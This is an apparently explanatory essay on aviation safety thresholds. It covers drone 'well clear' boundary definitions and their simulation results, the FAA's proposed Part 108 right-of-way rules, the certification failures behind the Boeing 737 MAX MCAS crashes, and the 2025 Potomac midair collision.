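The first two risk figures, 1.5 and 1.6 percent, are reassuring about the method because they nearly match despite coming from different data. Lincoln Laboratory generated both aircraft in each encounter from the statistics of 2007–08 radar tracks, while NASA simulated drone missions through recorded traffic from 2012. With 270 near misses, the difference between the figures could easily be due to chance. But both exercises covered only aircraft with transponders, and NASA left out days when bad weather affected the traffic.

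Cutting the vertical limit to 450 feet raised the risk per loss of well clear by about 40 percent and made early TCAS advisories more than nine times as common. The number of near mid-air collisions stayed the same because nothing in the simulation reacted to the boundary. About 4,900 encounters without a near mid-air collision no longer counted as losses of well clear.

The 450-foot limit does give a drone less time than a 700-foot limit would. Johnson and colleagues found many cases in which the aircraft were converging vertically at about 1,000 feet per minute when they reached 450 feet. At that rate, they would reach the 100 feet that defines a near mid-air collision in 21 seconds, compared with 36 seconds from 700 feet. The 35 seconds in the definition therefore doesn't guarantee 35 seconds' warning when an aircraft is descending onto the drone.

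K&L Gates' *Safe Separation*, a law firm's summary of the panel's work, describes the recommendation for large drones as 4,000 feet and 450 feet "with a 700 foot advisory alert". The 700-foot distance remained as a point at which to inform the pilot, but crossing it no longer counted as a failure.

The 30-second candidate would also have permitted passes at 500 feet. In NASA's simulation, it had a lower risk per loss of well clear than the version the committee adopted and set off fewer early TCAS advisories, but drones would have lost well clear about 50% more often. The fact that a number is easier for manufacturers to meet doesn't show that they pushed for it, and the 500-foot rule is enough to explain why the committee dropped 700 feet. That rule doesn't explain on its own why the committee trimmed one candidate instead of adopting the 30-second one.

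### 1.5, 2.2 and 5 percent

*Low C-SWaP Detect and Avoid* (Serres, 2019), a Lincoln Laboratory briefing, gives the risk figures differently. According to the briefing, the panel required an unmitigated risk below 5 percent and achieved 2.2 percent.

The 2.2 and 1.5 percent figures are compatible, because 2.2 percent matches NASA's result for the 450-foot version and the panel had tuned its candidates to 1.5 percent before the vertical limit was lowered. The origin of the 5 percent limit is less clear. Weibel and colleagues used 5 percent in 2011 because they could not feasibly compute anything lower, but Serres gives no source for it as a requirement, and Johnson and colleagues do not mention such a limit. The panel had plenty of room to cut the height if the 5 percent limit was in place from the start, but if the limit came later, somebody chose it when the answer was already known.

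### The risk ratio

An unmitigated risk describes the danger at the boundary and does not depend on how good the drone's equipment is. For the equipment there is another measure, the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio}=\frac{P(\text{collision with the detect-and-avoid system})}{P(\text{collision without it})}$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90 percent of the risk. Researchers usually calculate the ratio for near mid-air collisions, but they also calculate it for losses of well clear, so the committee needed a definition of well clear before it could test anything.

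The ratio that a drone must achieve follows from three other quantities, as the NASA analysis *NAS-wide Encounter Rate Evaluation using Historical Radar Data* explains: how often drones meet other aircraft, how risky those meetings are if nobody reacts, and how safe the airspace should be. In simplified form,

$$\text{required risk ratio}=\frac{\text{acceptable near misses per hour}}{\text{losses of well clear per hour}\times P(\text{near miss}\mid\text{loss})}$$

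where both quantities in the denominator assume that nobody takes avoiding action. Johnson and colleagues found about one loss of well clear per 50 drone flight hours with the 450-foot limit, and 2.2 percent of those led to a near miss. Suppose a regulator would accept one near miss per 100,000 flight hours (an invented figure, for illustration). The required ratio would be

$$\frac{0.00001}{0.02\times 0.022}\approx 0.023,$$

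so the detect-and-avoid system would have to prevent nearly 98 percent of near misses.

Moving the boundary barely changes this result. With the 700-foot limit, losses are more frequent but each is less dangerous, and the product of the two is the same because it is the rate of near misses without avoidance. The rise from 1.6 to 2.2 percent therefore doesn't mean a 40 percent rise in danger. The boundary affects safety through the sensors and alerts, which shape how the drone and its pilot respond.

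Serres tested the committee's boundary with an algorithm that followed the alerts. The risk ratio was 0.028 for near mid-air collisions and 0.12 for losses of well clear. These figures are for slower drones meeting aircraft without transponders, with perfect sensors and a simulated pilot who always turned as suggested. When Serres cut the sensor's range to two nautical miles, both ratios rose sharply.

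### When to warn the pilot

An alert has to come some time before the drone loses well clear, because the pilot on the ground must notice it, understand the situation, choose a manoeuvre, ask a controller for a change of clearance if there is time, and send the command. Johnson and colleagues tried several enlarged boundaries for the alert, mostly by raising the 35 seconds to 70, 90 or 110.

| Setting for the alert | Alerts in 24 days | Alerts followed by a loss of well clear |
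|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds, 450 feet | 21,319 | 55.9% |
| 70 seconds, 700 feet | 23,712 | 50.3% |
| 90 seconds, 700 feet | 29,230 | 40.8% |
| 110 seconds, 700 feet | 35,754 | 33.3% |
| 90 seconds, 900 feet, wider horizontally | 44,116 | 27.0% |

The percentages again assume that nobody reacts. A nuisance alert warns of a conflict that would not have happened even without a reaction, and pilots who get too many of them learn to ignore the system. Some nuisance alerts arose because the alerting logic projected both aircraft forward in a straight line, even when one of them was manoeuvring. Software with access to the drone's flight plan would produce fewer.

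In a head-on meeting, an alert at 90 seconds should come 55 seconds before the 35-second boundary. With the vertical limit left at 450 feet, the average warning time before the boundary was 30 seconds and the median only 17. Aircraft climb, descend and turn, so many became a threat only when they were already close. Raising the vertical limit for the alert to 700 feet brought both the average and the median above 25 seconds. The committee was discussing this combination of 90 seconds and 700 feet.

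Earlier alerts also require longer-range sensors. To detect nearly all the aircraft that would set off a 70-second alert, a drone needed a sensor range of seven nautical miles ahead and three behind. For a 110-second alert, it needed 12 ahead and five behind. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that the desired range might exceed what current radar could do, in which case the standard could allow some late alerts, but nobody had yet worked out what share would be acceptable.

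Park and colleagues had tested 32 combinations of range and field of view, using the 30-second candidate and seven days of the same year's traffic. Range had the most effect on how early the drone first detected a threat. How far the sensor could see to the sides mattered much more than range for whether the drone had the threat in view when well clear was lost. In more than 60 percent of the losses that the sensor missed, the other aircraft had been in view earlier, which suggests that software that keeps a record of aircraft after they leave the field of view could help.

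### What went into DO-365

RTCA released an interim standard in October 2015 and expected to finish it the following summer, after more tests. NASA had been flying Ikhana against crewed aircraft in scripted encounters over the Mojave Desert. In some, the remote pilot responded to an alert, and in others the drone flew a programmed avoidance manoeuvre by itself. The final standard, DO-365, came out in 2017. It contains the three-part definition of "well clear", from which the rest of its requirements follow.

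The interim version specified equipment that interrogates other aircraft's transponders, a receiver for the positions that aircraft broadcast, and a radar. The radar detects aircraft that neither answer interrogations nor broadcast their positions, and it checks the broadcast positions of those that do. The final standard requires the most urgent alert, the warning, to come on average at least 25 seconds before the drone would lose well clear. Thipphavong and colleagues modelled a system that added 15 seconds to that time and about 550 feet to the horizontal limits, as a manufacturer might do to allow for errors in predicting where the aircraft would go.

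Guidance on how to manoeuvre again risked conflicting with TCAS. If an airliner's TCAS tells its pilot to climb and the drone's software suggests climbing too, the manoeuvres can cause a collision. An earlier study had found that near mid-air collisions became more likely when a drone close to another aircraft changed its climb or descent rate by more than 500 feet per minute without coordinating. The committee therefore defined a region in which the drone's software may not suggest a new altitude or a change in vertical speed of more than 500 feet per minute. The restriction does not apply if the drone has received a message about which way TCAS is sending the other aircraft.

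SC-147, the TCAS committee, chose the numbers for this region: 50 seconds to closest approach, 50 seconds to reaching the same height, and 800 feet of vertical separation. The draft required both vertical conditions to hold, whereas TCAS requires only one. Two aircraft flying level, 500 feet apart vertically, will never reach the same height, so under the draft the drone's guidance would have stayed unrestricted while the airliner's TCAS might already be issuing an advisory.

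Thipphavong and colleagues tested the draft and two alternatives on 1.3 million simulated encounters. They ran every combination of a set of speeds, angles, climb rates and miss distances to make sure they included unusual cases, which an encounter model would rarely produce. The committee accepted one of the alternatives, which kept the same thresholds but replaced "and" with "or" and used the current height difference instead of the predicted one.

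This partly addressed the pilots' union's concern, since a drone built to the standard should not work against an airliner's TCAS, but it did not put TCAS on every drone. The interim standard required at least a pilot in the loop and left requirements for automatic avoidance manoeuvres to later work. It also excluded flight in airport traffic patterns and in the busiest controlled airspace near airports.

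The radar was the most restrictive part. Monitoring a boundary that can extend three nautical miles or more ahead takes a powerful radar, and the one the standard called for weighed over 50 pounds, according to Serres. A drone the size of a business jet can carry that much weight, but many smaller ones cannot.

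## 2017–2026: one phrase, several sets of numbers

In its second phase of work, RTCA's drone committee turned to aircraft too small or too cheap for the heavy radar, such as the Aerosonde and the Shadow, which fly at 40 to 100 knots. Lighter sensors have a shorter range, so these drones would have to stay out of ordinary airspace unless the committee made the well-clear boundary smaller.

There was a safety argument for a smaller boundary. The committee had made the 2017 boundary large partly to avoid setting off TCAS advisories. But TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a transponder, as Chen, Gill and colleagues point out in *Defining Well Clear Separation for Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operating with Non-cooperative Aircraft*, so a drone meeting such an aircraft would not set off an advisory. The extra room might be unnecessary in those encounters, whatever the size of the drone.

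### Four candidates

An earlier study had narrowed the choice to four boundaries, all with the existing height limit of 450 feet. NASA's *Evaluation of Non-Cooperative DWC with Open-Loop and Closed Loop Simulations* (2019), a briefing prepared with Lincoln Laboratory and the company CAL Analytics, compares them. The last row of the table is calculated from the definitions, for a drone at 100 knots meeting an aircraft at 170 knots head-on.

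| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | 2017 boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal limit | 2,000 feet | 2,200 feet | 1,500 feet | 2,500 feet | 4,000 feet |
| Time limit (modified tau) | 15 seconds | 0 | 15 seconds | 25 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Unmitigated risk | 5% | 5% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Range at which the drone must start to turn | 1.8 nautical miles | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 | – |
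| Risk ratio for near mid-air collisions, slow drones | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Distance at which well clear is lost, head-on | 7,400 feet | 2,200 feet | 7,200 feet | 11,900 feet | 16,900 feet |

With a time limit of zero, the boundary is a cylinder around the drone with a 2,200-foot radius. The researchers kept two other candidates as backups: the 1,500-foot one, originally proposed for flights near airports, and the 2,500-foot one.

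Chen and colleagues describe the unmitigated risk as the chance that two aircraft would breach the boundary if neither had a detect-and-avoid system. This appears to be a mistake, because NASA's counts fit the usual definition. In drone missions simulated against 21 days of recorded traffic, 434 encounters ended in a near miss and 8,170 breached the cylinder, a ratio of 5.3 percent.

### How far the sensor has to see

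NASA's researchers varied the sensor's range from one to eight nautical miles. Their software issued a "corrective" alert 60 seconds before a predicted loss of well clear, which gives the pilot time to consult a controller, and a "warning" at 30 seconds, which calls for an immediate turn. With the cylinder, 95 percent of first warnings came when the other aircraft was within 2.2 nautical miles. For the other candidates, that distance was between 2.7 and 3.3 nautical miles.

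A two-mile sensor still gave more than 25 seconds' warning on average for every candidate except the 2,500-foot one, but the corrective alert needed a range of at least four miles to keep 90 percent of its lead time. A drone with a short-range sensor can therefore often turn away in time, but its pilot may have to do so without asking air traffic control.

The head-on case shows why a time limit requires so much sensor range. At a combined 270 knots, the aircraft close by about 456 feet per second. Under the 2017 boundary, the drone loses well clear at 16,900 feet, or 2.8 nautical miles, so a two-mile sensor would detect the other aircraft only after that point. The 2,500-foot candidate puts the boundary at almost exactly two miles. The cylinder stays at 2,200 feet regardless of closing speed.

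To measure safety, Lincoln Laboratory simulated a million encounters between slow drones and aircraft without transponders. The drones' paths came from NASA's projections of 19 kinds of mission, and the other aircraft came from the laboratory's encounter model. With perfect sensors, the system prevented more than 97 percent of near mid-air collisions under every boundary, including the much larger 2017 one, and the differences between boundaries were not statistically significant.

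Much of the remaining risk came from encounters in which one aircraft turned, climbed or descended as part of its own flight within 30 seconds of closest approach, and no boundary could do much to reduce that risk. When the team cut the sensor's range to two miles, the near-miss risk ratio barely changed for the cylinder and the two smaller candidates with time limits, but it rose sharply for the 2,500-foot candidate and the 2017 boundary. In some of those encounters the drone was already inside the boundary at first detection, and the software's guidance for getting out was probably less effective than its guidance for staying out.

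The committee chose the cylinder. The time limit had required a longer tracking range without measurably improving safety. The cylinder also produced slightly fewer losses of well clear than the other candidates when sensors were perfect, though its losses rose noticeably too at a range of two miles.

This changed what a loss of well clear means. In the fast head-on meeting, a drone crosses the 2017 boundary 37 seconds before a collision and the cylinder less than five seconds before. The earlier boundary leaves time for a considered turn after a breach, but the cylinder may not, so alerts now have to come early enough to allow that turn. It also means that nobody can compare counts of losses under the two definitions, even though both go by the same name.

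### Blind spots and pilots

CAL Analytics ran another million encounters with the wider range of drones that the 2017 standard covers, at speeds up to 250 knots. These drones had that standard's radar, which detects aircraft up to eight nautical miles away but only within 110 degrees to either side of the nose. Their risk ratios were about five times those of the slow drones, mainly because the radar missed aircraft approaching from behind. Field of view affected the ratios far more than the choice of boundary did, and an all-round view nearly eliminated the difference between the two groups of drones.

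Slow drones with this radar were affected most, because other traffic tends to overtake them. For those flying at up to 100 knots, the near-miss risk ratio was 0.15 with otherwise perfect tracking. An earlier MITRE study that included sensor errors found a near-miss risk ratio of 0.22 for similar drones and a ratio of 0.42 for losses of well clear, which means the system would fail to prevent more than two in five of those losses.

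The simulated pilot was also more predictable than a real one. In Chen and colleagues' model, the pilot takes five seconds to notice an alert and form a plan, 11 more to talk to a controller if the alert is only corrective, and three to send the command. The pilot always makes the smallest turn the software suggests. The delays are averages from experiments with people, and the team deliberately left out the variation to isolate the effect of the boundary. That makes sense for ranking four candidates but is a weak basis for predicting how often drones will hit something. At a closing speed of 270 knots, a pilot who takes ten seconds longer than average uses up three quarters of a nautical mile, out of the two that a small sensor may provide.

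Simulations at NLR, the Dutch aerospace centre, support this. The usual estimates of collision risk were often too low, and the pilot's performance mattered more than any other factor. NLR also found that a drone strictly obeying its well-clear guidance could end up unable to pass other traffic, a problem that a collision count would miss. A pilot who can see the other aircraft would use some discretion there, as the old rule allowed, but software that treats every breach as a failure can't. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance when a breach is acceptable.

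### Smaller drones, smaller numbers

The cylinder was meant for drones flying at least 500 feet above the ground. In 2017, the government research panel behind the 2014 candidates recommended a different boundary for small drones, 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically, again with no time limit. ASTM uses these figures in F3442, its performance standard for detect-and-avoid systems.

The horizontal figure is close to the cylinder's, but the lower height limit cuts the volume by more than half. With a 450-foot limit, a drone flying at 400 feet would lose well clear of any aircraft passing overhead below 850 feet, compared with 650 feet under a 250-foot limit. A drone delivering parcels under a busy helicopter route would therefore spend much less time avoiding aircraft under the lower limit.

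### Part 108: who has to yield

The numbers matter only where the drone has a duty to keep clear, and the FAA has proposed changing when it does. In August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline, the agency published a draft rule, known as Part 108, for drones flying beyond their operators' sight. The rule would cover flights at or below 400 feet by drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, including their load, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*.

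The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice reopening the proposal for comment, sets out the new order of priority. A drone would have the right of way over a crewed aircraft unless

- the crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, through the standard transmitter (ADS-B Out) or an approved alternative;
- the meeting takes place in Class B or C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
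- the crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- the drone is over an area in the most densely populated of five categories.

The requirement that drones be able to detect aircraft not broadcasting their position would apply only in Class B and C airspace and over those most populated areas. Elsewhere, a drone could fly without the kind of sensor the committee had spent years specifying. The proposal also changes the meaning of "non-cooperative". The committee used the term for aircraft without a transponder, while the proposal uses it for any aircraft not broadcasting its position, which would include one with an older transponder that only replies when interrogated.

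Where the drone has priority, the pilot of the crewed aircraft must see it and give way. Under Andrews's model of visual search, a drone with five square feet of visible area would be 22 times harder to see than a Cessna 172 viewed nose-on at the same distance, though the proposal does require lights.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal discussed right of way. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, objected, as did groups representing helicopter crews, crop-dusters, balloonists and parachutists. Existing rules favour less manoeuvrable aircraft, and AOPA wants to keep that principle rather than base priority on the equipment an aircraft carries. NAAA, which represents agricultural pilots, pointed out that a pilot who legally switches off the transmitter would lose the right of way.

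Drones would also have priority in "shielded areas", within 50 feet of a structure, on the assumption that crewed aircraft seldom fly there. But helicopters that inspect power lines routinely do. VAI's *Part 108* reports that a small sample of the helicopter association's members flew more than 25,000 hours a year within 50 feet of structures.

Other commenters wanted the FAA to make every crewed aircraft at low altitude broadcast its position, and some called this the only workable way to prevent collisions. The FAA had considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but decided against proposing it because of the cost and burden. At two listening sessions in January 2026, drone interests disagreed over whether to rely on broadcasting or detection. The agency then reopened the comment period for two weeks. Its proposal made the right of way depend on equipment, and it asked, among other things,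 whether any device that would qualify as an alternative transmitter was available yet.

The *A54 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, a university research group, proposes a third arrangement, in which aircraft without ADS-B could reserve airspace to stay apart from the drones.

According to Ryan, the final rule has been under White House review since 10 July 2026 and is still unpublished. The old right-of-way rule therefore remains in force, and the priorities above are still a proposal. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

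### Tailored to the risk, or to the radar?

The same duty to stay well clear can require different distances for different aircraft. Pilots have always allowed more room for a fast jet than for a slow Cessna, and a boundary sized to avoid triggering an airliner's TCAS alerts makes little sense around an aircraft that carries no transponder. The strongest evidence that the cylinder was a sensible adaptation is that a slow drone using it with a two-mile sensor did about as well in simulation as one using the 2017 boundary with unlimited sensor range. The committee also applied the cylinder to large drones that can carry the heavy radar, which was unnecessary if the only aim was to let small drones qualify.

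But the available equipment did shape the choice. The work explicitly aimed to lower sensor requirements, and the cylinder's main advantage over its rivals was that it required less range. The committee also accepted an unmitigated risk of 5 percent, up from 2.2 percent for the 2017 boundary. On a slide in NASA's briefing, Lincoln Laboratory argued that the increase "may be acceptable" because the risk for the earlier boundary had been reduced from 5 percent to 2.2 percent only to accommodate TCAS. This supports the view that 5 percent was the original requirement, although the laboratory wrote the slide five years after the choice it describes.

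According to the same slide, the risk of a near miss after a drone has lost well clear, with its system working, should perhaps match the 2017 figure of 0.68 percent. The 2,500-foot candidate came closest, so a committee that insisted on matching that figure would have chosen the boundary that worked worst with a short-range sensor. That choice would not necessarily have been safer. The percentage tends to rise whenever a boundary shrinks, because a drone that breaches a smaller one is already nearer to the other aircraft.

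Fixing an acceptable rate of harm beforehand, and letting the distances vary as long as they keep harm within that rate, would separate tailoring from fitting. An FAA advisory committee asked for something like this in its *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). Some members wanted the acceptable risk to differ by type of operation, but the committee settled on two figures for all drone flights beyond the operator's sight, one for people in other aircraft and one for people on the ground. It proposed taking both from the fatality rates of general aviation (private and other non-airline flying), reasoning that the public already accepts those rates.

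That would make it harder to relax a limit quietly whenever a cheaper sensor came along. But it is a weaker guarantee of safety than it sounds, because the rates are per flight hour. If drones cause deaths at the same hourly rate as today's light aircraft but fly ten times as many hours, they will cause ten times as many deaths, and people who accepted the first total have not necessarily agreed to the second.

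The advisory committee also recommended giving drones priority below 500 feet over aircraft that do not broadcast, an idea the FAA later took up in Part 108. AOPA complains that the committee's industry leadership came entirely from the drone business, and calls the reliance on electronic broadcasting "unsafe and unfeasible" (AOPA, 2025). The case that the rule was fitted to the equipment is much stronger here than for the cylinder. NASA and Lincoln Laboratory had tested the smaller boundary against the larger one and published the results, including unfavorable ones. Part 108 would remove the drone's duty to yield in many of the encounters where detection is hardest, and the crewed aircraft's pilot would have to keep well clear by eye, without a numerical threshold.

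## 2018–2026: two disasters under certified limits

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017, the year RTCA published its full drone standard. The FAA had certified the aeroplane under a much older set of numerical limits, including aviation's one in a billion. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after take-off, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from one sensor set off a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down.

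### How a severity class sets the number

Engineers list the ways each function of an aeroplane can fail and assign each failure a severity class. The class determines how rare the failure has to be.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About $10^{-3}$, with no calculation required |
| Major | Less control, less redundancy or noticeably more work | $10^{-5}$ |
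| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, or a crew too burdened to cope reliably | $10^{-7}$ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | $10^{-9}$ |

Moving a failure up one class makes the requirement about a hundred times stricter, and the top class also prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when it was already high. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when a sensor showed too large an angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. Every MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) considered contrary to an FAA requirement.

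In September 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*. According to the report, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. That class allows one failure per 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure.

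For a less common part of the aeroplane's range of speeds and manoeuvres, Boeing used the "hazardous" class. A panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities looked at that calculation in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). Boeing had counted the low probability of flying in that range, one in a thousand, towards the target:

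$$\underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{MCAS fails}}\times\underbrace{10^{-3}}_{\text{aeroplane is in that range}}=10^{-7}$$

On this arithmetic, the equipment only had to achieve $10^{-4}$, so its requirement was looser under the more severe class than under the milder one. The panel objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was never meant for this purpose.

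### Four seconds

The "major" classification depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the stabiliser moving, because a wheel beside them turns and the control column gets heavier, and would correct it with the column or its trim switches. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which includes cutting off the electric motor.

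Under FAA guidance, test pilots were to wait before responding to a simulated failure, typically one second to recognise it and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers had turned this instruction into a design assumption that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds the stabiliser would move a little over one degree, which a pilot should be able to overcome.

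On the accident flights, the first activation lasted nine or ten seconds, enough to move the stabilizer about two and a half degrees. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming. The Lion Air pilots faced more than 20 activations in six minutes and fully countered all but the last few.

The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's figures. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. Test pilots also know which failure is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even for failures they were expecting.

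Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the real failure, the control column shook to warn of a stall, and pilots also received alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect a crew's ability to choose the right procedure.

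On the Lion Air aeroplane's previous flight, a different crew recovered by cutting off the stabiliser motor after several activations, and flew on to their destination. This makes Boeing's assumption understandable, but the class had to hold for ordinary crews. The Ethiopian crew also appear to have used the cutoff switches, within about a minute of the first activation, but by then the aeroplane was badly out of trim. Flight data suggest that they later restored power to the motor, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

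### More authority, same class

MCAS originally worked only at high speed. During flight tests Boeing found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 it decided to extend the function. Control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so MCAS needed to move the stabiliser further. The largest single movement rose from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the company concluded that the class should stay the same, according to the NTSB. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the formal safety assessment stopped at Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aeroplane with Revision E. The panel saw no documented safety analysis of either later revision. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical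 case, and that repeated activations were no worse than one because the crew would restore the trim each time.

A separate analysis of combined failures missed the problem for a different reason. Boeing had considered only the worst case for the angle-of-attack sensors, in which one stops working and the other gives a wrong reading. That case was already catastrophic, so MCAS could not make it worse, and Boeing did not update the analysis. A wrong reading from one sensor alone had been less serious before MCAS, and nobody checked whether it still was.

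The fault lay in Boeing's classification of the failure and its assumptions, not in the limits of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$. Had Boeing classed the failure as catastrophic, the ban on single failures would have ruled out relying on one sensor before anyone calculated a rate. Applying a numerical limit depends on classifications and assumptions that can go out of date while the number stays the same. The four-second assumption was doubtful from the start, but it mattered far more once MCAS could move the stabiliser four times as far.

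### Boeing employees working for the FAA

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to qualified private parties. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit of Boeing employees reviewed the company's designs and decided on the FAA's behalf whether they met the rules. The unit had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers, for five families of Boeing airliners.

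The FAA initially let the unit approve about 40 percent of the MAX's certification plans, and later added more. It at first kept control of the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated those too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's proposals independently. The panel believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It did not object to delegation in general, which most aviation authorities use because it gives them access to more expertise.

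The panel also found "signs of undue pressure" on the employees doing this work. The FAA's oversight office had already interviewed them, made a finding about pressure and required corrective action. Under Boeing's procedures, employees were supposed to try to resolve a problem inside the unit before taking it to the FAA's engineers. This makes it less likely that an employee with doubts would have raised them, though it doesn't show that a manager told anyone to class MCAS as "major".

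The panel was cautious about whether Boeing withheld information. Some FAA staff had heard about MCAS, but the details were scattered across documents and went to groups that did not talk to each other. A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that set training requirements was not fully aware of the function.

In the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the committee's Democratic majority staff went further and accused Boeing of concealment. Their most damaging example concerns the four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation and called the result catastrophic. Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

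In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department worth more than $2.5 billion, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training specialists about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of the two in March 2022, in the only trial of an individual over the crashes.

The evidence for the broader charge of regulatory capture is mixed. House investigators described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, but these concerned rudder cables and the lightning protection of another aeroplane. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the Transportation Department called the certification system effective and supported continued delegation. The case for capture is stronger for enforcement than for the rules themselves, since the severity classes and reaction times were decades older than the MAX. An agency with too few engineers and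 incomplete information could have made the same mistakes without favouring anyone.

### The fix and the 2020 law

After the second crash, the FAA said the MAX had gone through its standard certification process, and Boeing said the agency had considered MCAS in its final form. But when the House report came out, Boeing acknowledged mistakes and said it had learned hard lessons, and the FAA promised to work with the committee on improvements.

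The FAA's deputy administrator told Congress that, under Boeing's redesign, MCAS cannot operate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more, and that after acting once it can act again only if the problem has gone away (Shepardson, 2019). The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so this check would have kept MCAS off in both. The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. Its review listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues (FAA, 2021).

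Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Four of its provisions correspond closely to what had gone wrong:

- manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aeroplane's flight path without a command from the crew;
- the FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond;
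- the FAA must approve the employees who act on its behalf;
- supervisors who interfere with those employees face civil penalties.

The reforms have taken years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had complained that the FAA still let manufacturers use "geriatric guidance" on safety assessment, dating from 1988. The FAA replaced it in August 2024. The same year, it required manufacturers to run safety management systems, which are formal processes for finding hazards and checking that the remedies work. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still affect members' pay. In September 2025 the FAA returned some of the authority it had taken from Boeing, letting the company issue final certificates for individual aeroplanes on alternate weeks.

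Closer scrutiny also has a drawback. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) reports that some applicants said they had felt a need to avoid new features, even ones that might have improved safety, because the FAA had no accepted way to test them.

### The collision over the Potomac

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the east bank of the Potomac, and the jet was circling to land on runway 33, across the river. The maximum charted altitude for that part of the route was 200 feet. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) calculated that even at 200 feet over the shoreline, a helicopter would pass only about 75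 feet below an airliner on the normal approach. The gap was smaller further out over the river.

The collision happened at about 278 feet, with the helicopter above its limit. The Army had not made sure that its pilots understood how far their altimeters could be off. In any case, the FAA had not designed the route to keep helicopters away from airliners, so pilots had to do that by sight. The helicopter's instructor pilot twice reported having the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it visually, and the controller approved. The NTSB concluded that the crew had not positively identified the jet.

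The jet's TCAS, the airliner alarm that had constrained the drone boundary, worked as designed. It announced "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before impact but gave no instruction to climb or descend, because its designers had switched off such instructions below 900 feet to avoid needless alarms near airports. In an NTSB simulation, a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet cut the risk of a near mid-air collision by more than 90 percent.

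### Fifteen thousand encounters

After the accident, the NTSB obtained counts of how often helicopters and aeroplanes had come close to each other near the airport. The first three rows of the table cover 944,179 commercial flights, and the last two cover helicopters on Routes 1 and 4.

| Distance between the aircraft | Period | Encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 |
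| Under 600 feet horizontally and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 210 |
| Under 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 85 |
| 1,000 feet or less | January 2018 – February 2025 | 4,067 |
| 500 feet or less | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to a total. Most of the 15,214 encounters in the largest group may have been routine. A mile is not very far near a busy airport, and radar tracks do not show whether the pilots had each other in sight.

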